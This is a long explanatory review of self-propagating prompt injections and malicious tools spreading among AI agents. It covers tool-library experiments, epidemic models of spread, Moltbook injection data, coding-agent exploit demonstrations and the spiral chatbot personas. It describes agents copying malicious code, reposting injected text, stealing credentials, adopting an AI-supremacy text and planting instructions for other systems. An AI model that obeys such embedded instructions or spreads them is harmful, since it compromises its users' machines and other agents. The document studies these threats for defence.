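Some coding agents save the tools they write in a library so that later tasks can use them. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) examines what happens when an agent uses a malicious tool from such a library as an example when writing its own. The self-propagating text here is program code, and it spreads because the agent imitates it, not because the agent runs it.

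The library began with 232 ordinary programming tools and eight that the researchers had planted. For each task, the software showed the agent the five tools whose descriptions best matched it. The agent then wrote a new tool, and the software added it to the library. Agents could read the stored tools but couldn't run them directly, so a planted tool could do harm only if an agent reproduced its code.

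Wu and colleagues tested six models on 153 real programming problems. Depending on the model, the agent wrote a new malicious tool in 31 to 64 of the tasks (20.3% to 41.8%). Counting the originals, the libraries ended up with 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted. Nearly all the new tools also ran their payload.

The planted tools had features designed to encourage copying, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced tools with these features in 41.8% of tasks, the highest rate of the six models. It also reproduced a plain malicious tool, without those features, in 11.1% of tasks, so imitation alone was sometimes enough for a tool to be copied.

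The choice of tasks made these rates higher than they would be in general use. The researchers selected problems that involved programming tools similar to the planted ones, and asked the agent to write a reusable tool every time. When they gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro all 500 problems from which they had drawn the 153, its rate fell to 25.8%. An agent that usually ran existing tools instead of writing new ones would also have fewer opportunities to copy.

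### Deleting the original

In all these experiments, the host does at least part of the copying, so deleting the original message, document or tool does not remove the host's copies.

Wu and colleagues tested this by running their library for five more rounds. In each round, the software replaced half of the library's other tools with ones the agent had just written. In one version the planted tools stayed, and in the other the researchers removed them after the initial round.

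Removing the planted tools did not stop the spread in three of the six models. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced a malicious tool rose to 68% by the fifth round, slightly above the 66.7% it reached when the planted tools stayed. The share rose to 29.4% with Gemma 4 and held steady with Devstral. It declined slowly with GPT-OSS. With MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it fell immediately to the level expected without an attack.

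DeepSeek-V4-Pro had copied the planted tools more often than any other model, but its own tools were so specialised that searches for later tasks stopped finding its malicious copies once the originals were gone. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 wrote more general tools, and about 65% of later tasks retrieved a malicious one. To spread, a copy in a library has to be easy to find as well as likely to be imitated, just as a memory in Lee and Tiwari's towns had to rank highly before it could influence a conversation.

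DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate also depended on how quickly the library changed. With the planted tools still present, the rate stayed near its original level when a quarter of the other tools changed each round, and settled at about 53% when half changed. When three quarters changed, it reached 60.1% and was still rising in the last round. Rapid turnover can therefore help a malicious tool spread if the replacements come from agents that are already copying it.

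Deleting the original should work better where copies depend on it. Two of Zhang and colleagues' three routes used a fixed web page or a marketplace skill. If the page or skill were removed, infected agents would keep the text in their operating rules but would direct others to something that no longer existed. The main version of the shared-document attack also needed the attacker's service to restore its copies. Shutting down the service would leave the weaker process, in which assistants must reproduce the text themselves.

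Otherwise, an owner has to find copies that the hosts made, often in different words or under new names, and some may be inactive. In the tool experiment, regularly replacing half the library would gradually have removed malicious tools that no task retrieved. A library that never discards anything would keep them, and a later task of the right kind could bring one back into use.

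## When an instruction spreads and when it dies out

A self-propagating instruction can infect an agent and still die out, because the agent must infect others before it loses its copy. Epidemiologists measure this with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects. If a host meets k clean agents per work cycle, infects each with probability p, and keeps its copy for D cycles on average, then:

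R = k × p × D

For example, if an agent meets two clean agents a day, has a 10% chance of infecting each, and keeps its copy of the instruction for ten days, it infects two others on average.

When R is above 1, each generation of infections tends to be larger than the last. With R = 2, a single copy leads to about a thousand new infections in the tenth generation. When R is below 1, the generations shrink. With R = 0.9, an outbreak that starts from a single copy ends after ten infections on average, including the first. R does not measure how fast a text spreads, since one hop might take a minute or a month.

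### Resets and the genetic growth factor

Suppose each host infects a new agents per cycle (a = k × p), and owners then reset a fraction r of all infected agents, including the new ones. Each cycle multiplies the number of infected agents by:

(1 − r)(1 + a)

Suppose an infected agent is reset with probability r each cycle and otherwise infects an average of a other agents. While infections are rare, the number of infected agents is multiplied by (1 − r)(1 + a) each cycle, so the text spreads if r < a/(1 + a). The growth factor for a rare selfish genetic element has the same form, (1 − c)(1 + t), where c is the fraction of offspring the host loses and t is the transmission bias. A newly infected agent has (1 − r)/r cycles on average in which to infect others, so the average number it infects before being reset is R = a(1 − r)/r, which is above 1 under the same condition.

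The bias t in one formula can't exceed 1, while a in the other has no upper limit. If each host infects three agents per cycle, the text keeps spreading unless owners reset more than three quarters of the infected agents every cycle.

### Two contacts or six

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured infection one meeting at a time, so their figures give p directly. The 88% of hosts with the copy in the governing file had a success rate of 55%, and the other 12% had a rate of 17%. The average chance of infection per contact is therefore:

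0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

A host needs about two contacts with clean agents (1/0.50) to sustain the spread. If every copy were in an ordinary file, the host would need about six.

These numbers assume, among other things, that each contact is an independent chance for the instruction to spread. Repeated contacts with the same agent may not be independent, since an agent that refused once may refuse again for the same reason. Contacts in this experiment were also long, with ten turns for each agent. A brief exchange in a busy channel would probably be less likely to spread the instruction.

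The calculation also treats all hosts as identical. If half the agents that a host meets run a model that always refuses the text, the host needs four contacts instead of two. It also assumes that both kinds of host produce the same mixture of copies. If copies in ordinary files mostly led to more of the same kind, they could die out while copies in governing files kept spreading.

Finally, it assumes that nobody cures a host before it has made its contacts. Suppose an owner has a 20% chance of resetting an infected agent after each contact. The agent then makes five contacts on average, and R is 2.5. If the chance is 50%, the agent makes only two on average, and R falls to about 1.

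The first hop is a poor guide to later ones. The agent that the researchers infected by hand passed the text on 61% of the time, and transmission failed on its side in only 1% of meetings. A test of the first hop alone would suggest that 1.6 contacts per infected agent were enough to keep the instruction spreading.

### How early copies die out by chance

An instruction can die out even when R is above 1. If every host meets three clean agents and has an even chance of infecting each, R is 1.5, but the first host will infect none of them one time in eight. Even if it infects some, those agents may infect no others.

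Let x be the probability that the line of infections from one host eventually dies out. A contact contributes nothing lasting if the agent escapes infection (probability 0.5), or if it becomes infected but its own line dies out (probability 0.5x). All three contacts must end in one of these ways, so:

x = (0.5 + 0.5x)³

The smallest solution is 0.24, so about a quarter of such introductions fail. Wu and colleagues apply the general form of this result to malicious code in tool libraries. If an attacker plants several copies and they spread independently, the attack fails only if every line dies out. With five copies, the chance of that is below 0.1%. A text that arises once by accident is therefore much more likely to die out by chance than one that somebody releases in many places.

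The risk of early extinction also depends on how evenly hosts spread the text. If one host in ten infects 15 others and the rest infect nobody, R is still 1.5, but a single introduction dies out about 94% of the time. Spread was less uneven in the simulated offices with shared documents, but more than half of the infected assistants there still infected nobody.

Even when R is below 1, a text may take a long time to disappear. The chance that any copies remain after n generations is at most the starting number of copies times R to the power n. With 30 copies and R = 0.5, this limit falls below 3% after ten generations. With R = 0.9, it takes about 60 generations to fall below 5%. Someone who watched the text spread for a few weeks could easily mistake this for an outbreak that sustains itself.

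### Projections for whole networks

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of a large network, in which the infectious item was an image rather than text. Agents that could read images saved it in their memory and passed it on when they chatted with other agents. In a simulation of 256 agents, the image infected all of them. An attacker targeting one agent per round would have reached at most an eighth of them in 32 rounds, and ordinary prompt injections infected none. In a simulation of a million agents, the image reached almost all of them before round 32.

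Infection-and-recovery models describe this kind of spread with two rates, one for agents becoming infected and one for infected agents losing their copy of the instruction. Early growth is exponential because each infected agent can infect others, but it slows as uninfected agents become scarce. In the simplest version, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 50% when R is 2 and 80% when R is 5.

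A model with one fixed infection rate suited the simulations in *Agent Smith* because agents stored and passed on the same image, so the infection did not weaken as it spread. Text may lose its instructions after agents retell it a few times, and the model can't represent that loss. It also assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other.

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of model to project how their text would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They took the infection rates from their trials but assumed that each agent met five others per cycle and that owners cleaned 5% of infected agents per cycle. The projected share of agents that ended up infected was about 95% with Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant language model, and about 97% with MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant. With MiniMax-M2.5, the infection came close to that level within seven or eight cycles.

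Even when owners were assumed to clean half of all infected agents every cycle, the projected share of infected agents was between 37% and 58%, depending on the model. The instruction died out only when each agent also met just one other per cycle. In that case, at the average success rate of 63%, the growth factor is 0.5 × 1.63, or about 0.82.

The assumed numbers largely determine these results. Zhang and colleagues give a reproduction number of 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5, but this counts only the new infections in one cycle. Over the whole time a host stays infected, it would be about 80. With so many contacts and so few resets, almost any text would spread. If we put a success rate of only 5% into their equations, 77% of agents still end up infected. The projection is therefore a poor way to compare models, and we can't use it to estimate how much of a real network a text would reach.

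The model probably overstates the spread for other reasons as well. The success rates include repeated attempts on the same target, which an agent may not have time to make with five others every cycle. The model also keeps the success rate constant over many hops, but in the chain tests, text sent in full succeeded at 74% of hops, compared with 96% in the single-hop trials with the same language model. Real platforms may also shorten or filter long messages.

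In one respect it understates the spread, because the success rates leave out agents that passed the text on without running the payload.

An R calculated from averages can also be too high or too low. An agent that keeps meeting the same five colleagues runs out of uninfected ones, so the spread slows long before most of the network is infected. Now suppose only one agent in ten is susceptible, and each host meets five agents before its owner resets it. With an 84% success rate against susceptible agents, R is 0.42 if agents mix at random, and the text dies out. If the susceptible agents mostly talk to one another, for instance because one company runs them all on the same model, R within that group is close to 4.2.

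### Crowding in a tool library

Wu and colleagues had better data for testing a model of spread, because they had measured each part of it in their tool library. They modeled the malicious tools as a branching process, in which each copy independently leaves some number of copies in the next round. They calculated R by multiplying the chance that an agent copies the tool when a search retrieves it, the number of tasks that retrieve it per round, and the share of new tools that the library keeps. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, R is 0.442 × 18.25 × 0.910, or about 7.3.

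They then compared these predictions with what happened over five rounds after removing the planted tools. The last column below gives the average factor by which the share of tasks producing a malicious tool changed each round.

| Model | Chance of copying | Tasks that retrieve the tool | Share of new tools kept | Predicted R | Observed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.442 | 18.25 | 0.910 | 7.33 | 1.15 |
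| Gemma 4 | 0.317 | 18.50 | 0.758 | 4.44 | 1.04 |
| Devstral | 0.517 | 16.68 | 0.760 | 6.55 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.200 | 6.54 | 0.993 | 1.30 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax | 0.308 | 5.86 | 0.984 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.450 | 12.30 | 0.995 | 5.51 | 0.46 |

The model predicted growth for all six, but only two grew. Wu and colleagues describe the predictions as roughly ten times too high, although by their own figures the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 12.

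Part of the gap comes from the measure used. A share of tasks can't exceed 100%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next started at about 35%, so its share could not have grown by an average factor of more than about 1.24 per round over five rounds. No experiment of this design could have shown sevenfold growth. But this ceiling does not explain why the malicious tools declined in other libraries, especially their collapse with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax.

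The researchers attribute much of the error to crowding. To estimate how often searches would find a malicious tool, they added one copy at a time to the original library. In the real process, the library held many copies at once and each search returned only five tools, so copies that suited the same tasks competed for those five places. A tool by DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched 12 tasks on average when tested alone, but once the planted tools were gone, searches retrieved none of the model's malicious copies in 765 task attempts. In the four libraries where malicious tools lasted longer, searches retrieved them between 287 and 741 times.

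The evidence is against another possible explanation, that agents copied less. In those four libraries, agents copied malicious tools written by other agents at least as often as they had copied the planted ones, and about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often with three of the models. What crowded out the copies by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax is less clear. The cause may have been the harmless tools that the same models wrote, which would resemble the malicious ones in style and subject, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

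Competition from harmless tools also made attacks harder to start. When the researchers cut the number of ordinary tools from 232 to 64, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from 41.8% to 60.1%. Planting eight copies of the malicious tool instead of one raised the rate from 19.6% to 41.8%, but planting sixteen raised it only to 43.1%, because most searches that could find a malicious tool were already finding one.

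### When a larger population helps

Crowding makes each copy less effective as copies become common, but copies can also become more effective as their number grows. In the 1930s, the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in harmful water in a group than alone. If a species depends enough on cooperation, its population may decline when it is small and grow only above a certain size, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect.

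Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply this idea to AI agents that obtain computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. In their model, a population of N agents loses a fraction μ of its members each period. If every agent acts alone and succeeds with probability q, and each success adds κ agents, the population grows when κq > μ. This is the usual threshold at R = 1, and it doesn't depend on N.

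If the agents work together on one attempt, the probability of success, p(N), can rise with the size of the group. Assuming each success adds κN agents, the population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. In the paper's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but must succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. Each doubling of the population reduces the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%. A group of 16 therefore dies out, while a group larger than about 463 keeps growing, even though no single agent has become more capable.

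The figure of 463 is an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumed benefit of cooperation. If each doubling reduced the chance of failure by 1.4%, the threshold would be about 5,800 agents, and at 3.4% it would be about 170. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that larger populations are no easier to detect. They note that OpenAI had run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published data on teams doing cybersecurity tasks stopped at 16.

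Their model counts active agents, whereas R for a self-propagating instruction counts hosts of a text. Such a text can spread through existing agents without adding any, and a single copy can start an outbreak if each host can infect others by itself. It would have a population threshold only if several hosts together were much more persuasive than one. Papadopoulos and colleagues saw infected agents in the programming team discuss how to convert or "purge" the clean ones, but did not measure whether an agent's chance of infection rose with the number of infected teammates, so we don't know whether self-propagating texts have such a threshold.

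### Conditions that changed the rate of infection

In all these models, the chance of infection is an input. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested what changes it, mostly by varying one condition at a time in their chains of brief meetings.

Resistance varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when the file describing the agent's character was empty. Both models treated self-copying as a reason to refuse, whatever the payload. But capability alone did not predict resistance, since GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Resistance also depended on the text. In the programming team, GPT-5.4 and Haiku 4.5 rejected the supremacy of AI over humans, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model adopted it.

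The researchers developed the texts on Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may have resisted partly because the texts did not suit them. This explanation is less likely for Sonnet 4.6, because the researchers also tried and failed to develop texts specifically for it.

The results from the tool library are similar. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of the six models, copied malicious tools most often, but Devstral, the smallest, was close behind. The ranking also changed with the task, so an owner can't safely rank models from one test. On a second set of programming problems, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 41.8% to 24.6%, while the rate for MiniMax rose from 20.3% to 30.7%.

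An agent's identity and task also affected how easily the text spread. Agents whose character file said only that their identity was not yet defined were easier to infect than agents with OpenClaw's default text. A vivid character did not guarantee protection, since an agent told to be a pirate accepted the text and carried out its instructions in pirate slang. Agents with programming tasks spread the text less, mainly because their project files distracted them. The tasks reduced attempts to spread the text more than they made the next agent suspicious, and an infected agent might start spreading it again after finishing its work.

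Framing the conversation as social media also reduced infection substantially, because agents trusted the messages less. A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped the spread almost completely.

The researchers tested the effect of a public channel more fully by building a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. For the instruction to spread, an infected agent had to include it in a post, and another agent had to find the post, save the text and later post it again. Some posts infected a first reader, but none infected a second, even when the agents had no defined identity. Unrelated posts distracted the readers, and infected agents diluted the text when they wrote their own posts.

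The researchers had some success only when a conventional program did the copying instead of the agent. That version passed one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% of the time with GPT-5.4, but it didn't work on Haiku 4.5. They did not test it over several hops. A 5% success rate would be too low to sustain spread through private conversations with a few agents, but a public post might reach far more than the 20 readers needed to keep it spreading.

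The layout of the network matters because it determines how many hops a text needs. In the programming team, adoption was low when the first agent could reach only one colleague. This may be partly because the researchers had developed the texts in the layout where the first agent could message everyone, so a text could score well even if no other agent spread it. A text developed in the restricted layout might have done better there.

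In a dense network, each agent has more contacts to infect, but an attacker has less need for an instruction that copies itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an attacker who can post directly to every agent on a public site may do better with ordinary spam. Self-copying helps an attacker most in a sparse network, such as a company where only a few agents receive outside messages, even though each infected agent there has fewer chances to infect others.

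### What the genetic theory predicted

The theory of selfish genetic elements correctly predicts that a text needs contact with lineages that don't yet carry it to spread. The two network layouts are weak evidence for this, because restricting the first agent's contacts also added a hop. A stronger test would vary how often agents from separate groups meet while holding constant the number of hops to reach them.

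The theory also predicts that growth slows as copies become common, because more of them end up where there is no rival to displace. Crowding in the tool library had a similar effect, but it was much more severe for some language models. In the genetic model, an element that can invade keeps spreading, though more slowly, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro's malicious tools stopped appearing in searches.

The theory did not predict the effects of the model, the agent's identity, its task or the framing of the channel. An embryo can't reject a chromosome, so the condition for a gene to spread has no term for whether the new host accepts it. The epidemic formula includes a probability of acceptance, p, but doesn't predict its value. Researchers have to measure p for each combination of text, model and channel, and again after several hops.

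## What has been found in deployed systems

In a laboratory, researchers know which agent had the first copy of an instruction, and they can read every agent's files. In deployed systems, they usually see only public posts or a security company's account of an attack. A headline about a "self-replicating" instruction may describe a file that no agent has ever obeyed. Reports of such instructions offer four grades of evidence:

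1. **Posted:** someone put the instruction where agents could read it.
2. **Obeyed:** an agent read it and did what it asked.
3. **Passed on:** because of the instruction, the agent sent or saved a working copy.
4. **Several hops:** agents caught the instruction from other agents' copies and passed it on in turn.

Thousands of identical posts may not show that a text spread between agents, since one person with a script can produce them. To show that an agent passed a text on, researchers need reason to think that its owner didn't ask it to. To show that the text spread over several hops, they also need to find agents that got it from another agent's copy rather than from the original.

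As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document an instruction making several hops between agents outside a test. OpenAI found self-copying injections in simulated training environments but said in September that it had seen no sign of them in real incidents, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains how OpenClaw agents join. The owner installs a skill, which tells the agent to add Moltbook to its scheduled tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a list of steps from Moltbook's server and follows them, reading recent posts and sometimes writing one. The agents therefore regularly read text by strangers, and OpenClaw lets them save that text to their governing files. Anyone who took over the list on the server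 could also instruct all the agents at once, without the instructions having to spread from one agent to another.

The reported figure that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained hidden instructions comes from *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026). Riegler and Gautam, from the Simula institute in Oslo, collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the site's first few days. They found instructions meant to manipulate other agents in 506 posts, or 2.6% of the posts, but don't describe how they identified these instructions.

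These 506 posts are evidence of attempts. About 60 came from one account, which posted almost the same text each time. The text asked agents for upvotes and followers but didn't ask them to repost it. Riegler and Gautam call such techniques effective, but they don't report how many agents obeyed. Some other posts had hundreds of thousands of upvotes, which they say could reflect real engagement, manipulated votes or both. Their sample included nearly half of the site's posts but only about 1% of its comments, which might have shown whether an injection worked. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler adds that people had instructed the most prolific manipulators to behave that way.

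*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* found that a much higher share of items on Moltbook, about 10%, contained injections. The difference probably comes from what each study counted as an injection and when it collected its data, so neither figure is a reliable guide to agent networks in general.

A test by the security company Zenity Labs provides better evidence that agents obey instructions in posts. The Decoder reports that Zenity's researchers published Moltbook posts with links to a site they controlled. Within a week, more than 1,000 different agent endpoints in over 70 countries had visited the site a total of about 1,600 times. The researchers deliberately kept the request harmless, and opening a link is a much smaller step for an agent than rewriting its own files and recruiting other agents.

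Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for actual copying of instructions in an archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They first removed every post that mentioned a heavily spammed crypto token, which halved the archive. A keyword search then found about 35,000 posts with wording that might belong to a self-propagating instruction, and the researchers used a judge model to narrow these to about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. To find related posts, they looked for shared links or unusual names, shared ten-word sequences, and similar meaning.

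In each group of related posts, one account or a handful of accounts had written most of the text. The most prominent case was an invitation to post in a section called m/askmoltys. The invitation also asked agents to repeat it in their own posts and save it in memory. Seven accounts, posting in sync, wrote the great majority of the copies. Some other agents reposted it, so the text spread one step beyond the seven accounts, but the reposting ended soon after those accounts stopped posting it.

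Crustafarianism, a religion for AI agents, spread slightly better. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, and others kept posting for a short while after that agent slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's governing file and memory, but other agents wrote fewer than ten posts containing it. The religion also became popular with people online, so some of the activity may have come from curious owners.

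Some agents could have infected others and still produced this pattern. If 100 agents copied a text from the original accounts and R was 0.3, they would infect about 30 others, which would infect about nine, and the text would disappear within a few rounds. The archive would look much the same if R were zero, but very different if R were well above 1, at least for texts that the search could find. The search relied on explicit wording and covered only posts, so it could have missed subtler texts or copies in private messages and files. It also couldn't detect agents copying one another in the token campaign that the researchers excluded.

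### Why the simulated network resisted

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' private imitation of Moltbook, too, no text spread beyond the first agent that read it. The researchers filled the site with posts by six agents running models from Anthropic and Google, then put the infected post at the top so that a new agent would be sure to see it. If the new agent saved the text, they wiped its context, moved the site forward two hours and let the agent post again. Even a text with a harmless payload, which asked agents to create a file saying that they belonged to the network, failed to spread at this step.

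Besides distrust and distraction, the researchers attribute the limited spread to dilution. Infected agents mixed in ideas from the posts around them, which were mostly about consciousness and identity. In one published example, an agent turned a short set of steps into a philosophical essay that mentioned the steps only in passing. Even clear posts seldom infected other agents, so diluted ones had almost no chance of doing so.

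Some features of the simulation may have made spread harder than on Moltbook. After the two-hour jump, agents often recognised the same few names and might have seen no point in posting to them again. Every agent had also only just joined. Papadopoulos and colleagues still think their simulated site was easier to infect than Moltbook. That seems plausible, because an attacker on Moltbook can't guarantee that a post will be at the top when an agent looks.

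### Coding tools, email assistants and marketplaces

*We Found a Self-Replicating AI Agent Virus* describes the closest match to a self-propagating instruction in a coding tool. A public code repository was presented as a way for coding agents to collaborate across sessions. It contained instructions for agents to put the same text into any other agent system they created, up to a set number of generations. The repository had ten stars (users' bookmarks) and one fork (a user's copy), which is hardly evidence of an outbreak.

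Researchers have shown that coding agents can follow similar text. Mozilla's 0DIN team hid prompts in repositories that looked clean and got Claude Code to run commands that gave outsiders access to a developer's machine. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) records this in a database of AI incidents and hazards, although it was a demonstration. heise online's *39C3* describes AgentHopper, a proof of concept by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which an infected coding agent spread the injection to other repositories on the same machine.

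The worms that reached real developers in 2026 spread as ordinary programs, even when they involved AI tools. According to ai-era.pages.dev's *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm*, attackers hid a worm in 19 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in February. It planted hidden prompts that directed coding assistants to read out a developer's keys and passwords. These prompts were part of the payload, and ordinary code did the copying. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes another worm, Miasma, which used configuration files that coding tools and package managers run automatically when someone opens a folder or installs a package, so no model had to read the files and follow instructions in them.

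Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, predicted in March that a real agent worm would soon start in an open-source project that uses agents to write or review code. The prediction followed an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, that installed OpenClaw on about 4,000 developers' machines. The installed agents apparently had no instructions, so no text spread between them. Nine months later, the reported worms fit the predicted setting better than the predicted mechanism, since they steal credentials and copy programs.

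Tool marketplaces have also distributed malware. Fortune (2026) reports that attackers uploaded, within days, 14 fake skills to ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills. The skills posed as crypto trading tools and infected users' computers. Attackers used one that reached the front page to trick people into pasting in a harmful command. People installed the skills and pasted the command themselves, and there is no sign that infected agents published further skills.

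Most of the evidence on email assistants still comes from the laboratory. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI 'worm' targeting generative AI systems* notes that Morris II had not appeared in the wild and that its makers didn't test it on a publicly available assistant.

AI systems can also plant instructions that no person wrote. The Decoder reports that during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent left malicious instructions where other automated AI systems could find and execute them. This was a one-off injection unless the instructions also led the systems that read them to plant copies.

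| Case | Strongest evidence | What made the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 506 posts in the Simula sample | Posted | The posting accounts |
| Self-copying instruction in a repository | Posted | No known copying by agents |
| Instructions planted in the UK test | Posted | The agent under test |
| SANDWORM_MODE's hidden prompts | Posted, as a payload | A conventional program |
| Zenity Labs' links on Moltbook | Obeyed | The researchers |
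| 0DIN's attack on Claude Code | Obeyed, in a demonstration | The researchers |
| AgentHopper | Passed on, in a demonstration | The infected coding agent |
| m/askmoltys | Passed on, one hop at most | Mostly seven accounts |
| Crustafarianism | Passed on, possibly with people's help | Mostly one account |
| Miasma and the fake ClawHub skills | None of the four grades | Conventional programs or people |

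### The spiral personas

People seem to have copied self-promoting texts between chatbots on a much larger scale. In September 2025 Adele Lopez described chatbot personas that talked about spirals, consciousness and surviving the end of a conversation. Users posted the personas' writing on Reddit and elsewhere, and other users pasted it into their own chatbots. Lopez recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands.

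One user reported that a short text recreated the same persona in chatbots from several companies, though models that reason at length before answering tended to drop it. Some texts may also have passed through several chatbots in turn, because users took material from forums and posted their chatbots' replies there. Nobody seems to have traced such a chain, though. A person also decided at every step whether to copy the text, which makes the personas closer to chain letters than to instructions that spread among agents.

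Lopez called the personas parasitic when they caused a user tangible harm, and readers objected on several grounds. One argued that people who believe a persona is sentient may post its texts to help it, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism. Lopez replied that a host's consent or good intentions don't affect whether something behaves as a parasite. Parasites can change what their hosts do, which supports Lopez's reply. But people can have their own reasons to post, and a persona's apparent wish to spread may echo the user's interests. Another reader compared the chatbot to a curved mirror that enlarges a person's ideas and reflects them back.

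The critic who raised altruism also pointed out that we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing what people believe and why they copy. This is a stronger objection to the theory than to the label, because the chance that a person passes on a text plays the same role here as an agent's chance of infection does in the epidemic formula.

The evidence of harm is also limited. Lopez could not honestly call most cases harmless, but gave few details of individual users' delusions, partly to protect their privacy. One former user described months of symptoms that another reader recognised as mania. We can't tell from one person's account how often the personas cause harm, or whether they trigger such episodes or become part of episodes that have already begun. The personas could still be selfish replicators without being parasites, since a selfish element can be neutral to its host.

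### Why confirmed spread is scarce

On Moltbook, the most likely explanation is that agents rarely copy text accurately. They read the site often, many posts were written to manipulate them, and the archive is public. The Zenity test suggests that they weren't especially hard to influence, at least when the request was small. They seem to have found it much harder to save a text and repost it intact, as agents did in the simulated network. But we can't calculate an infection rate from the archive, because nobody knows how many agents read each post.

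Too few contacts who use AI assistants may explain more of the scarcity in email. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (Miessler, August 2026) suggested that attackers may be waiting until more people let AI read their messages. Suppose an infected assistant emails 20 people before its owner resets it, and the text infects one in five of the similar assistants it reaches. If everyone has one, the text infects four more assistants on average, so R is 4. If only one person in ten does, R is 0.4 and the text dies out. The same text could therefore fail this year and spread later, when more people have such assistants.

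Attackers also have easier methods. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes worms that steal a developer's publishing credentials, add themselves to every package those credentials can reach, and repeat the process on the next developer's machine. These worms don't need a model to follow their instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that self-propagating texts take a lot of effort to develop and don't work reliably across models. They add that in current agent teams, compromising one agent is often enough to get into the machine they all share. This would explain why skilled attackers haven't tried harder to make self-propagating texts work, but we can't infer from it that they would fail.

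Poor detection is harder to assess. Outsiders can't search private email or company files, or the contexts of agents whose sessions have ended. A search for exact phrases can miss a reworded copy, and an owner has little reason to look for a text that does no visible damage.

Selfish genetic elements can be hard to detect for similar reasons. A distorter that is suppressed, or carried by a whole population, may be detectable only in a cross with another population. The suppressed one passes to only its fair share of offspring until it meets a genome without the suppressor. Similarly, an instruction that every agent in a company carries could be mistaken for a house rule, and one that current models ignore could remain unnoticed in old files until the company changes models. An owner could run a test comparable to the cross by letting a clean agent work with the others in a sealed-off environment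 and then checking the clean agent's files.

The comparison is less worrying for public networks, because a text has to spread before every agent carries it, and an archive would contain dated copies from when it was spreading. Undetected spread is therefore more plausible in private email and company systems than on Moltbook.

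## Harm to the host and when suppression is worth its cost

An owner has little reason to defend against an instruction that does no visible damage, so the harm an instruction does should affect how long it survives. Population genetics has a precise version of this idea, which is that a suppressor spreads only if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the selfish element does.

### The parliament of genes

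Suppose a gene on a male's X chromosome destroys the sperm that carry a Y. Neighbouring genes on the X also benefit, because they are carried in the same sperm. Genes on the other chromosomes gain nothing from this, and they lose if the male has fewer offspring. The biologist Egbert Leigh called the genes that benefit a "cabal" and the rest of the genome the "commonwealth". Natural selection favours any mutation in the commonwealth that silences the sperm-killing gene, and the commonwealth has far more genes in which such a mutation can occur. Leigh therefore compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority usually wins.

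The majority is often very large. Scott and West estimate that the Y chromosome carries about 0.1% of the genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, and plasmids an average of 3.6% of the genes in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

Their model takes the distorter that spreads when c < t/(1 + t) and adds a suppressor on a different chromosome, so offspring inherit the two independently. One copy of the suppressor switches the distorter off completely. The suppressor reduces the organism's offspring by a fraction s, but only when the distorter is present.

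If every organism already has the distorter, one without the suppressor loses a fraction c of its offspring, and one with it loses s instead. While the suppressor is rare, each generation multiplies its number of copies by:

(1 − s)/(1 − c)

This is above 1 when s < c, so the suppressor spreads if it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distortion does. The transmission bias t doesn't appear, because the suppressor benefits only by increasing the number of offspring the organism has.

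In one of Scott and West's examples, k is how far the distorter shifts a trait from the value that is best for the organism. The bias is t = 0.87k, the harm is c = 0.9k^1.5, and the cost of suppression is s = 0.15.

| Strength k | Bias t | Harm c | Suppressor's factor per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.92 | The distorter spreads and no suppressor invades. |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 1.00 | The suppressor roughly breaks even. |
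| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 1.10 | The distorter spreads, then a suppressor invades. |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.32 | – | The distorter can't spread in the first place. |

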